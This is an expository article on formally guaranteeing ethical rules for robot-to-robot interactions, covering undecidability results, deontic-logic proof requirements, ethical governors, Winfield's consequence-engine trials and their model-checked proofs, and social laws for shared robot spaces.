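# Guaranteeing ethical constraints on robot-to-robot interactions by formal design

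## What it means to guarantee a rule between robots

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to build machines that follow the moral and legal rules of the people around them. Much of its literature concerns what robots do to people, and a smaller part concerns what they do to each other, such as the messages they send, the instructions they give and the space they take up. Some researchers hold that engineers can design robots so that these interactions provably obey a code, meaning a set of ethical or legal rules in a form that a machine can apply. Others have proved that no general method can check whether every robot obeys such a code. The two claims can both be true, because proving that one robot obeys a code does not require a method that works for all robots. Much of the disagreement arises because authors mean different things by a guarantee.

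### The robot as a repeating cycle

Roboticists commonly describe an autonomous robot as repeating a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The robot reads its instruments and any incoming messages, updates its record of the surroundings, computes what to do next, and then moves or sends something. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) bases a formal model on this cycle. In the model, a robot's program, current memory and sensor readings together determine its next action, and every pass through the cycle has to end in finite time.

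A robot-to-robot interaction is any message or physical action by which one autonomous robot affects what another does. For example, a robot may inform or advise another, instruct it to shut down, block its way by parking across a doorway, or collide with it. In their theorems, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concentrate on messages by which one robot tries to get another to do something, usually something adverse. They judge the interaction by the sender's action, whatever the receiver then does. Most legal systems treat incitement the same way, holding that the inciter has done wrong even if nobody follows the suggestion.

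Suppose robot B is waiting to cross a warehouse corridor where a person may be walking. B can't see along the corridor, but robot A can, and A can send B either of two messages, "clear" or "wait". The robots' ethical code has a single rule, which is that A must not send "clear" while a person is in the corridor. If A only ever sends "wait", it obeys this rule, but B never crosses. A proof that the robots obey the code is no evidence that they do their job, and vice versa.

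### Asimov's laws and what they leave out

The best-known code for robots is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in full in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Clarke (1993) stresses in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that Asimov's fictional engineers build the laws into the circuitry of the robot's brain, so that the robot is physically unable to break them. This is the idea of a guarantee by design, but without a proof.

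All three laws concern human beings or the robot itself. None of them directly forbids a robot to mislead another robot, block its way or wreck it. The Second Law requires robots to obey only human orders, so it doesn't settle whether B should act on an instruction from A. These omissions make sense if, as Clarke remarks, the laws appear to secure humans' continued dominion over robots.

How robots treat each other can still affect people. If A wrongly sends "clear", B rolls into the corridor and may strike the person walking there, although A touched nobody and B did as instructed. Clarke points out that robots can harm people or their property indirectly as well as directly, and that the damage may be purely economic. For example, two robots that block each other in a doorway can stop a warehouse without injuring anyone. Applying the First Law to A's message, on the ground that sending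 it leads to an injury, would require A to predict what B will do with the message. Asimov used this difficulty in a story about harm divided among several robots.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proof that a robot never breaks its ethical code as long as certain stated assumptions hold. For a program *p*, a code *C*, and a set of assumptions *E* about the world and the other robots, the proof shows that every action satisfies *C* in every possible run of *p* during which *E* holds. The proof covers runs that nobody has tested, but not runs in which *E* fails.

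Suppose A's program reads the corridor sensor, chooses "wait" if the reading is "person" and "clear" otherwise, and then sends the chosen message. Suppose also that a person is in the corridor when A sends its message. If nobody enters between the reading and the sending, the person was already there when A took the reading. If the sensor detects every person who is there, the reading was "person", so the program chose "wait". If the radio transmits what the program chose, A did not send "clear". This proof depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail in a real warehouse. The one about timing is easy to overlook. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann make a similar assumption, that a robot's picture of its situation stays valid long enough for that robot, and any robot dealing with it, to act on that picture.

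The proof also establishes less than the warehouse owner presumably wants, which is that B hits nobody. That requires further assumptions, for instance that B enters only after a "clear" from A, and that no one walks into the corridor while B is crossing. A claim that "the robots are safe" may mean either what the proof establishes or that B hits nobody.

### Verification, enforcement, construction

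Engineers can reach a guarantee by different routes, and the routes need different proofs.

Verification means deciding whether an existing program always obeys the ethical code. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe formal verification as a comprehensive mathematical analysis of a system against precise requirements. The most popular kind is model checking, in which software checks all possible executions of the system against the requirements, usually automatically. They state explicitly that the analysis concerns one particular system. For example, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports the verification of an executable model of an "ethical consequence engine", a component that selects actions by their expected outcomes. The verification showed that the model selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way, but only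 if it can. The language for describing such engines also depends on someone outside the system having settled the ethical priorities beforehand.

Enforcement works while the robot is running. A component called an ethical governor checks each proposed action just before the robot carries it out, and blocks the action if it breaks the code. Charisi and colleagues place the governor among the methods that constrain a system's choices by rules from an ethical theory. In the warehouse, a governor would sit between A's planning step and its radio, and would replace "clear" with "wait" whenever the sensor reading is "person". This allows the planning program to be as complicated as one likes, since the proof needs to cover only the governor and the fact that no message can bypass it. The governor does need a harmless action to fall back on, such as "wait" in this example, and not every situation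 offers one.

A program is correct by construction if its designers build it using only steps that they know preserve obedience to the rule. For example, A's programmers might have no separate instruction for sending "clear", only one that reads the sensor and then sends "clear" if the corridor is empty and "wait" if it is not. Any program they write this way obeys the rule, under the same assumptions as before, and nobody has to analyse the finished program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) defends this approach for AI systems generally. It argues that one can list AIs that are proven to behave well, all built from a finite set of operations that are also proven, and that the guarantee should therefore come from the architecture rather than from inspecting an arbitrary model afterwards.

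### One program and every program

The claim that some method can decide, for every program, whether it obeys the code is much stronger than the claim that one particular program obeys it. A well-known result in the theory of computation shows why the stronger claim may be false.

The halting problem asks for a method that takes any computer program and determines whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work of the 1930s established that there is no such method. The shortest proof is in a letter to *The Computer Journal* by Strachey (1965), who had heard a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgotten the details. Suppose a test T exists that returns "true" for every program that stops and "false" for every program that does not. Then one can write this program, P:

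    P:  if T(P) is true, loop forever
        otherwise, stop

If T returns "true" for P, then P loops forever, so T is wrong. If T returns "false", P stops, so T is wrong again. Hence no such T exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The proof rules out only a test that is right about every program, and anyone can still see that many programs stop.

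Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result from stopping to nearly everything else that a program does. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. The corridor rule shows why. Imagine a checker that could correctly decide whether any ordinary program that takes a sensor reading and returns a message obeys the code. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then returns "clear" whatever the reading was. If Q runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it never wrongly returns "clear". If Q stops, the new program returns "clear" even when a person is in the corridor. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether Q stops, which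 no method can do for every Q.

Properties of the program text, however, can be decidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is decidable by counting. Whether a program contains a plain "send clear" instruction is also decidable, by reading it. If the program can send "clear" only through the safe compound instruction, it obeys the rule. This test rejects some obedient programs, such as one that contains the plain instruction but never reaches it. Designers who work by construction willingly accept this limitation.

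Rice's theorem limits verifiers that must handle every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that returns "wait" to every input can be certified safe on infinitely many inputs. Authors sometimes claim more than the theorem supports. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from it that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs, which follows only if the verifier must handle every program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a teaching proposal, holds that the guarantees of program-verification systems can never be total, which is right as long as "total" means "for arbitrary programs".

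Rice's theorem also does not apply directly to robots, so the impossibility theorems about robots need their own proofs. The theorem concerns programs that take an input and may or may not return an output, whereas a robot keeps receiving inputs and must respond to each in finite time. Running Q first would freeze A in its planning step. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann decline to apply the theorem directly for this reason. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise note that embedded systems should not terminate, and they use a different undecidable problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait such as being moral is decidable for arbitrary machines.

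The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern machines with unlimited memory, but every real robot has limited memory. A deterministic machine with *N* possible internal states and no inputs must either stop or return to an earlier state within *N* steps, and if it returns to one, it will repeat the same cycle forever. So one can decide whether it halts by running it for *N* steps. If the machine takes inputs, one can follow every possible reading from every state it can reach and look for a forbidden action. If A remembers only its last reading and its last message, it has four internal states and two possible new readings, which makes eight cases to check by hand.

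This escape works only in principle. A memory of a million bits has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, too many for any computer to check one by one. Model checking works when the system, or a simplified model of it, is small or regular enough. Charisi and colleagues, who favour the technique, consider it scalable only "within reasonable parameters". Finite memory also does not defeat every impossibility argument. In one, a robot consults the checker about its own next message, which requires only bounded storage.

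### The two positions

Charisi and colleagues hold that if a system follows mathematically specified rules, engineers can potentially verify its high-level behaviour formally. Melo and colleagues accept that no method can verify every possible system, and conclude that designers should build from proven parts. Both claims concern robots designed to be verified.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue that, under their assumptions about how robots work, no feasible deterministic checker can determine for all robots and situations whether one robot's action towards another obeys a non-trivial code. They conclude that verifying ethical or legal conduct in practice requires either doing without knowledge of non-trivial properties or limiting the programs that robots may run.

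## Proving that a robot's choices obey a code

One way to limit the programs a robot may run is to assign all its ethical decisions to a single component, write the code for it in a formal language, and prove properties of that component alone. Several research groups have designed such components since 2005. Some search for a proof that an action is allowed, and others block or rank the actions that the rest of the robot proposes.

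### Acting only on a proof of permission

The strictest proposal comes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States. A first version, *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, was a 2005 symposium paper of the AI society AAAI. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) then set out the general method, in reply to predictions that AI would inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally. Under this method, a robot may perform an action only if it has a proof that the action is permissible under a code humans have selected.

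The proofs use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means "p ought to be the case". An action is forbidden if one ought not to do it, and permissible otherwise. The standard system also has an axiom against conflicting duties, which states that p and not-p cannot both be obligatory.

Standard deontic logic doesn't specify whose duty something is. For example, "The patient ought to receive her medicine" leaves open which robot should bring it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which can express both that a particular agent ought to see to it that something happens and that the agent does see to it. They note that this logic is decidable, meaning an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. Determining what such a code requires is therefore much easier than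 determining whether an arbitrary program will comply with it.

Besides the code, the robot needs to reason from general truths about time, events and actions, and from particular facts about its surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital where it works. If the automated reasoner can't reach an answer, the robot suspends what it was doing, and human overseers work out the answer with an interactive proof system.

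In the previous section's warehouse, robot A would need to prove that it is allowed to tell robot B the corridor is clear before doing so. The rule against sending "clear" while a person is there is not enough, because a list of prohibitions doesn't imply that anything is allowed. The code also needs a rule that A may send "clear" if the corridor is empty, and A must establish that it is empty. If the sensor gives no reading, A has no proof and sends nothing. A governor that blocks only the actions it finds in breach of a rule would let the message through in the same situation. Requiring a proof means that a robot does nothing when it lacks the necessary information, which is harmless in this corridor but may be harmful at a patient's bedside.

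Bringsjord and colleagues defend the use of logic mainly on grounds of trust. They argue that a robot can pass any number of tests and still fail on the next case, whereas a proof also covers untested cases. They add that ethicists from Aristotle to G. E. Moore have stated and defended their theories in sentences, which are easier to translate into logic than into numbers. They can't see another approach that would work, but they don't claim that all others must fail.

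### Two robots in a hospital

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient who is on life support and expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, whose medication is very expensive. Each robot can take one bad action. R1 could switch off the life support so that the patient's organs can go to five people waiting for them, and R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money.

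The two choices combine into four outcomes. In the best, R1 maintains life support and R2 gives the drug. If R1 maintains life support but R2 delays the drug, the outcome is bad. It is worse if R1 ends life support while R2 gives the drug, and worst if R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug.

The overseers have four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is a common-sense code for R2, and O\* extends it to R1. The duties each code imposes determine which outcomes it leaves open.

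| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Outcomes left open | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | Worse, worst | No |
| O | None | Give the drug | Best, worse | No |
| J\* | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst | No |
| O\* | Maintain life support | Give the drug | Best | Yes |

The overseers assume each code in turn and use a theorem prover to check whether the best outcome follows. It follows only from O\*, so they install O\*. Bringsjord and colleagues report that they implemented this reasoning and explain how to reproduce it with an ordinary theorem prover.

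Under code O, R2 behaves impeccably, but R1's patient may still die because O imposes no duty on R1. A guarantee about one robot therefore doesn't extend to the whole ward. The example also provides little guidance on how robots should treat each other, because R1 and R2 work side by side without exchanging messages or getting in each other's way. To cover robot-to-robot interactions, the code would need further rules, such as one for what R2 should do if R1 tells it to withhold the drug.

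The derivation also depends on an easily missed premise, that the robots fulfil their obligations. O\* implies only that R1 ought to maintain life support, so the prover needs this premise to conclude that R1 does maintain it. Bringsjord and colleagues assume it for "stringent" obligations, roughly those that a robot is obliged to have, and they treat the duties in the example as stringent. They describe the assumption as natural, which it is for a robot that acts only on proofs, but the engineers have to make it true. The theorem shows that O\* is the right code to install if the robots comply with it. The hospital proof does not cover whether R1's software complies.

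### Placing the control in the operating system

A component that searches for proofs is useless if other software can control the motors without its approval. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) propose that every robot's operating system should contain an "ethical substrate", a layer that separates all higher-level programs from the sensors and motors. This layer would have to approve every action, and ideally also every installation, removal or update of a program.

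The case for building ethical controls into a robot's operating system rests on two concerns. Anyone who steals the robot can strip out ethical software that sits above the operating system, and owners add modules that nobody designed with ethics in mind. In one fictional example, a healthcare company buys a "deep-empathy" module called COLT for its robots. One robot is caring for a dying man whose young daughter will be left destitute. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT concludes that the robot should do the same.

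A simplified version shows why it isn't enough to check the modules one at a time. COLT makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs. A separate information-gathering module has established that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way of earning any. According to the robot's background knowledge, meeting this need means giving the patient money, the robot must have money to give it, and it can get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity. The robot also has the information that selling drugs is illegal, and its designers have forbidden it to do anything illegal.

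Only COLT contains the obligation, and the facts about money are in the other module, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord find that both pass when checked separately. When a theorem prover combines all the statements, it derives that the robot must sell drugs, which contradicts the prohibition. The substrate could then reject the new module or look for the smallest change to the statements that removes the contradiction.

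This is a convincing argument for checking modules together, but the proof concerns nine short formulas and depends on each module's description of itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work in any way, even by choosing at random, provided that it comes with a list of its knowledge and of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. If the list is wrong, the consistency check at installation proves nothing about the module's behaviour, and the substrate has to catch the bad action later. They acknowledge that their own system, under development at the time, did not meet their requirement. It used ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so other actions went ahead without approval.

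### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed its governor for autonomous weapons, where the constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe how it handles each action that the planner proposes:

1. The governor compares the proposal with a set of constraints. Each constraint has a logical form, derived from propositional or deontic logic, with text alongside it.
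2. If the action satisfies the constraints, the governor passes it on to be carried out. If it does not, the governor suppresses it or transforms it.
3. After intervening, the governor notifies the planner, which can make a new plan for the immediate task or for the whole mission. It also warns the human operator of the possible breach.

Without the notice to the planner, the planner might keep proposing the same forbidden action. In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, Arkin said he expected the design to work for service robots too, because he had intended it to be general from the start.

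A governor of this kind can only judge what the planner proposes. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues object in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that ethical behaviour sometimes requires an action that the normal controller would never suggest. Suppose A has correctly told B that the corridor is clear, and a person then steps into it. A should send "wait" at once, but if its planner has already moved on to another job, it won't propose that message, and the governor will have nothing to block or change. A component that only vetoes therefore can't satisfy the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law.

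### Predicting the consequences of each action

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues at Bristol tried to deal with inaction by giving a robot a consequence engine, an internal simulator with models of the robot itself, its surroundings and the other agents nearby. The engine simulates every action available to the robot and records what would happen to each agent. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* gives suggested scores of 0 for an agent that is safe, 4 for one in a collision and 10 for one that falls into a hole.

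The robot then chooses an action by a simple rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least unsafe for the human. The robot will therefore normally avoid bumping into people, but it may deliberately collide with someone to keep them from falling into a hole, because a collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall has a score of 10.

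Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) describes the trials, which used small wheeled robots, one with the engine and another standing in for a human. The hole was virtual. The experimenters told the ethical robot where it was, but the stand-in could not detect it and drove straight towards it. The ethical robot had its own destination, but when it predicted a fall it turned aside and headed for the stand-in. The stand-in's collision-avoidance program then made it swerve away, and the rescue succeeded in every run.

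The team then added a second stand-in, heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued both stand-ins 3 times and one of them 16 times. In the other 14 runs (42 per cent), it rescued neither, although it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one stand-in, detecting the other, changing course, and reaching neither in time.

I think the 14 failures came from the selection rule rather than bad luck. The rule evaluates one action at a time and has no term for a rescue already begun, so at each moment switching to the other stand-in could look at least as good as continuing. A proof that every choice complies with the rule would also hold for these runs, but it would not have prevented the failures.

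The trials also bear more directly on robot-to-robot ethics than their designers intended. The "humans" were robots, so in each rescue one robot drove at another to change its course. A code that forbade robots to obstruct each other would have prohibited every rescue.

### What the 2015 proofs covered

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield used model checking to prove properties of all possible runs, not only those in the trials. Their tool analysed Java programs, but the original robot ran on Python code that mixed the ethical reasoning with everything else. They therefore built a new version of the engine and put it in a much simpler world, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes.

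This world was a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination, but it could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole. They sometimes fell in when the hole lay between them and the robot, because the robot moved only in straight lines and could not cross safely.

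The team then proved a weaker statement. Whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole. They proved this for each human separately and were somewhat surprised that both proofs succeeded, since one would expect the robot to have to choose when both were in danger. In every such case, the hole cut the robot off from the second human, so it had no real choice. A probabilistic analysis of the same model found that the first human never fell in and the second fell in with a probability of 71.9 per cent.

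These figures are very different from the trial results. The paper attributes the gap to the crude grid and to differences in how the humans moved. I think the most useful lesson of the exercise is that a proof about a model applies to a robot only as far as the model resembles the robot.

The team's second approach did not model the world at all. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let each one have any combination of four predicted results: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no choices, or 65,536 combinations, and the model checker covered them all. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if the other three actions are predicted to do the same. Similar proofs confirmed the rest of the order of priorities.

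The theorem would hold for the same engine in any setting with four actions and these outcomes, even one without grids or holes. It doesn't guarantee that the simulator's predictions are true. If the simulator wrongly predicts a safe outcome, the engine can select a fatal action without violating the theorem.

### Checking a robot that can take the initiative

In a 2019 paper, Bremner and colleagues tried to bring the proof and the physical robot closer together. They added an ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller, between the part that chooses tasks and the part that turns tasks into movements. A simulator predicts the result of each proposed task. If all of them would let the human come too close to danger, a planner generates three more, each sending the robot to a point on the human's path. A decision module then picks the best task, and a recorder logs the reasons.

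They used Asimov's laws as a test code, while acknowledging that these are not a serious proposal. The decision module compares tasks two at a time. It prefers the one that keeps the human further from danger. If they are equal, it prefers the one that better carries out a human order, then the one that is safer for the robot, and finally the one with the better chance of a successful interception. Two tasks count as equal on a criterion if both are good enough, so small sensor variations don't make the robot change its choice.

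This design was adopted partly because the earlier robot, which combined everything into one weighted score, was hard to verify. When scores can be arbitrary numbers, a model checker has an enormous or infinite number of cases to check. With pairwise comparisons, it only has to check the cases where the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal.

Bremner and colleagues tried the system on two small humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot again stood in for a human. When it walked towards a dangerous object, the ethical robot intercepted it, but from the side, because it had misjudged the walking times. In another trial, the stand-in had ordered the ethical robot to go to the dangerous object, and the ethical robot intercepted the stand-in before carrying out the order. The paper reports one demonstration, described as representative, for each set-up,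 so it gives no success rate to compare with Winfield's 33 runs.

For the verification, the team automatically translated the decision module into a form that the model checker could analyse. They then checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

- The module never selects a task that puts the human in significant danger if the alternative is safer for the human.
- If it selects a task that is worse for carrying out the human's order, the alternative puts the human in more danger.
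- If it selects a task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative is worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute on a desktop computer. With three tasks, the team stopped the analysis after a week without a result. The team completed the proofs only after adding assumptions about how tasks compare, chiefly that the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3. The restricted model still had 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as the two-task model, and the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours.

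Transitivity matters for more than speed, because if the comparisons form a cycle, there is no best task and the module selects nothing. The robot would still satisfy all three properties, since they apply only when it selects a task. The model checker quickly found such a case in the unrestricted model. With the added assumptions, it proved in about three days that the module always selects a task. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the assumptions hold for objects in ordinary space, and they describe a way to monitor such assumptions while a robot is running so that it can react if one fails.

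The team considers three tasks sufficient for the model checking because the planner generates three. But in the rescue trials, the module compared those three with the two that the controller had already proposed, so it had five to choose from. The model checking didn't cover this case, though I see no reason to expect the module to go wrong with five, since it picks the task that beats every other in a direct comparison.

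The proof therefore guarantees only that the decision module ranks tasks in the intended order, given the simulator's output. Bremner and colleagues say that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. They also acknowledge that the translation cannot be checked against an official mathematical definition of Python, because none exists. For full assurance, they recommend a tool that analyses Python programs directly.

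### Can an ethical rule be a specification?

All of these proofs compare a robot with a written code, and the code itself may be wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a mistake of their own to reject the common argument that once the people affected by an explicit code have read and approved it, a robot that follows it is correct by construction and needs no more checking.

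One group of designers was working on a smart home that could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that a bad result may not be the means to a good one. The designers assigned a value of 10 to people being safe and a value of minus 1 to the lights being on, because lighting uses electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if there was a fire at night.

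The system refused to evacuate people. They could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. Having the lights on had a negative value, so the plan used a bad result as the means to a good one. The principle ruled this out even though the benefit was ten times as large as the harm.

Each part of this specification looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher doubt that most people asked to approve it would have noticed the problem. The designers couldn't agree on the right correction. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that that use is no longer a step towards safety. This correction changes only the description of the facts, so the same ethical principle can forbid or permit an evacuation depending on how a programmer describes the lights' use of electricity.

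Errors can also enter in translation between logic and English. In their manuscript, Bringsjord and colleagues give a formula for J\* in which R2 ought to delay the painkiller, but they explain it in English as a duty of R1. The slip is harmless because the surrounding text makes the meaning plain. But an overseer who approved only the English sentence would have approved a different code from the one the robots ran.

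Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers can state and check two kinds of property. The first is that the program correctly implements the chosen ethical theory, usually by always selecting the least bad option under that theory. The proofs about the consequence engine and the NAO robot establish properties of this kind. The second is that the code gives the right answer in particular scenarios where people already agree on what that is. "In a fire, the house always evacuates, whether it is day or night" is an example, and checking it exposes the mistake about the lights.

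Their other scenario is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its ethical code ranks harm to people as the worst result, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. A model checker checked the possible combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft chose as its designers wanted. For instance, it landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

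Scenario checks work like tests with known answers, except that a model checker can cover every variation of the scenario. They can't be used when there is no known answer. Dennis and Fisher give the example of trolley problems, in which people disagree about whether to save five people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death.

How much of an ethical code can be written as a specification therefore depends on its rules. The corridor rule is easy to specify because it mentions only one message and the presence of a person. Asimov's First Law is harder. Bringsjord and colleagues observe that it needs a more expressive logic than their hospital example because it refers to all robots, all humans and all states of affairs. In their sample formula, a robot ought to prevent any state of affairs that is injurious to a human. The formula is precise, but someone still has to define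 "injurious" for the machine. A rule that robots must not mislead each other would likewise need a definition of misleading that a program can apply.

### Conflicting rules and the choice of a code

Conflicts between rules are a serious problem for a robot that acts on proofs. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, he doesn't perform it.

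This situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to, which contradicts the axiom against conflicting duties. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A robot that may do whatever it can prove permissible could then prove that any action is permissible, so the code would no longer constrain it.

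The paradox arises because somebody has already failed in a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their method, as it stood in 2006, could not handle such failures, which they expect because humans will break rules even if robots never do. Among robots from different manufacturers, such failures would probably occur whenever another robot follows a different code or none. Bringsjord and colleagues mention that other deontic logics can handle these cases and say they were working on mechanising those logics.

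Contradictions can also come from reports of the facts. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents, which may have received them from others. They regard inconsistent reports as virtually certain in this setting, so the agent needs a way to weigh the arguments for each report before it concludes what is allowed.

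Winfield's and Bremner's robots avoid contradictions by ranking the rules, so that a lower rule applies only when the higher ones leave more than one option. A coherent ranking always produces an answer, but the answer can be crude. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* gives the example of a robot that could avoid its own destruction by moving slightly too close to a person. Most people would probably allow this, but a ranking that always puts humans before robots rules it out.

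Someone also has to choose the rules and their order. Bringsjord and colleagues leave this to human overseers and express no preference among ethical theories. This neutrality is uncomfortable, because if the overseers had chosen J, the same method would have proved that R1 ought to switch off its patient's life support. Winfield gave his robot no rule for choosing between two people in danger, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule.

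Engineers make some of these decisions without calling them ethical. The NAO robot's thresholds determine how close to danger a person can get before the robot treats it as a problem. For the last trial, Bremner and colleagues reduced this distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that an added rule favouring a longer wait at the meeting point could work in their small arena. With both changes, the robot intercepted the person's stand-in much closer to the dangerous object than before. The proofs about the decision module hold for either distance.

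Bringsjord and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to write an adequate code for some robots, in which case their approach cannot help. They strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles clearly in English or another natural language.

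## Rules designed for a whole group of robots

Robots that each follow their own rules can still collide if those rules differ. Some researchers therefore write a single set of rules for all the robots in a shared space and prove what happens when they all comply. This is probably the strongest way to guarantee how robots will interact, because each designer can rely on the other robots following the same rules. If every warehouse robot keeps to the right, for example, a designer can rule out head-on collisions without knowing anything else about the other robots' programs.

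### Social laws

The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz call such rules social laws. They presented the idea in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). One of their examples is a project to fill a new building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots. Department members would each program their own.

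A social law restricts every robot a little, in advance, and leaves the rest to the individual programmers. It is a compromise between two other approaches. In one, a single programmer plans all the robots' movements together, but has to reprogram every robot whenever another is added. In the other, everyone programs freely and the robots negotiate when they get in each other's way, which they might have to do at every step.

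Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, at most one for each action. Each constraint pairs an action with a condition, and no robot may take that action in a state where the condition holds. For example, a constraint might pair "enter the junction" with "another robot reached the junction first".

The law also changes what a robot can predict. Without information about other cars, the planner of a car turning left at a junction has to allow for both a completed turn and a crash, but it can leave out the crash if the other cars are known to obey the traffic rules. In the model, the possible results of an action depend on the robot's state, the action and the law in force, and a stricter law never adds a possible result. But a stricter law also leaves the robot fewer actions to choose from, so a designer can easily forbid too much.

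Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore look for a "useful law". The designer lists the focal states, which are the states that robots may need to reach. A law is useful if a robot in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state, whatever legal actions the other robots take. A ban on all movement prevents collisions but fails this test. A warehouse law that lets robot A send only "wait" also fails, because robot B could then never cross the corridor.

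When several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the robots as little as possible, which gives each robot the most room to adapt if its abilities or goals change.

### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check fairly quickly whether a proposed law is useful, but no known method is comparably fast, in every case, at finding such a law or showing that none exists.

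The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a robot's journey. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the solver has to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause becomes one step of the journey, and the robot can try to take it with an action named after any of the clause's three terms. The action "x" moves the robot forward only if the law forbids "not-x", and vice versa. No law can make both work, just as no letter can be both true and false. A law that lets the robot finish its journey therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and puzzles of this kind are known to be NP-complete.

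This is a much milder obstacle than undecidability. With finitely many states and candidate laws, trying every law eventually gives the right answer, and designers only have to do this once, before the robots start work. The problem also becomes tractable for some kinds of robot, such as one whose state consists of a few separate components, like its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, with only a fixed number of laws affecting each component. People can also devise laws by hand, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did with their traffic laws.

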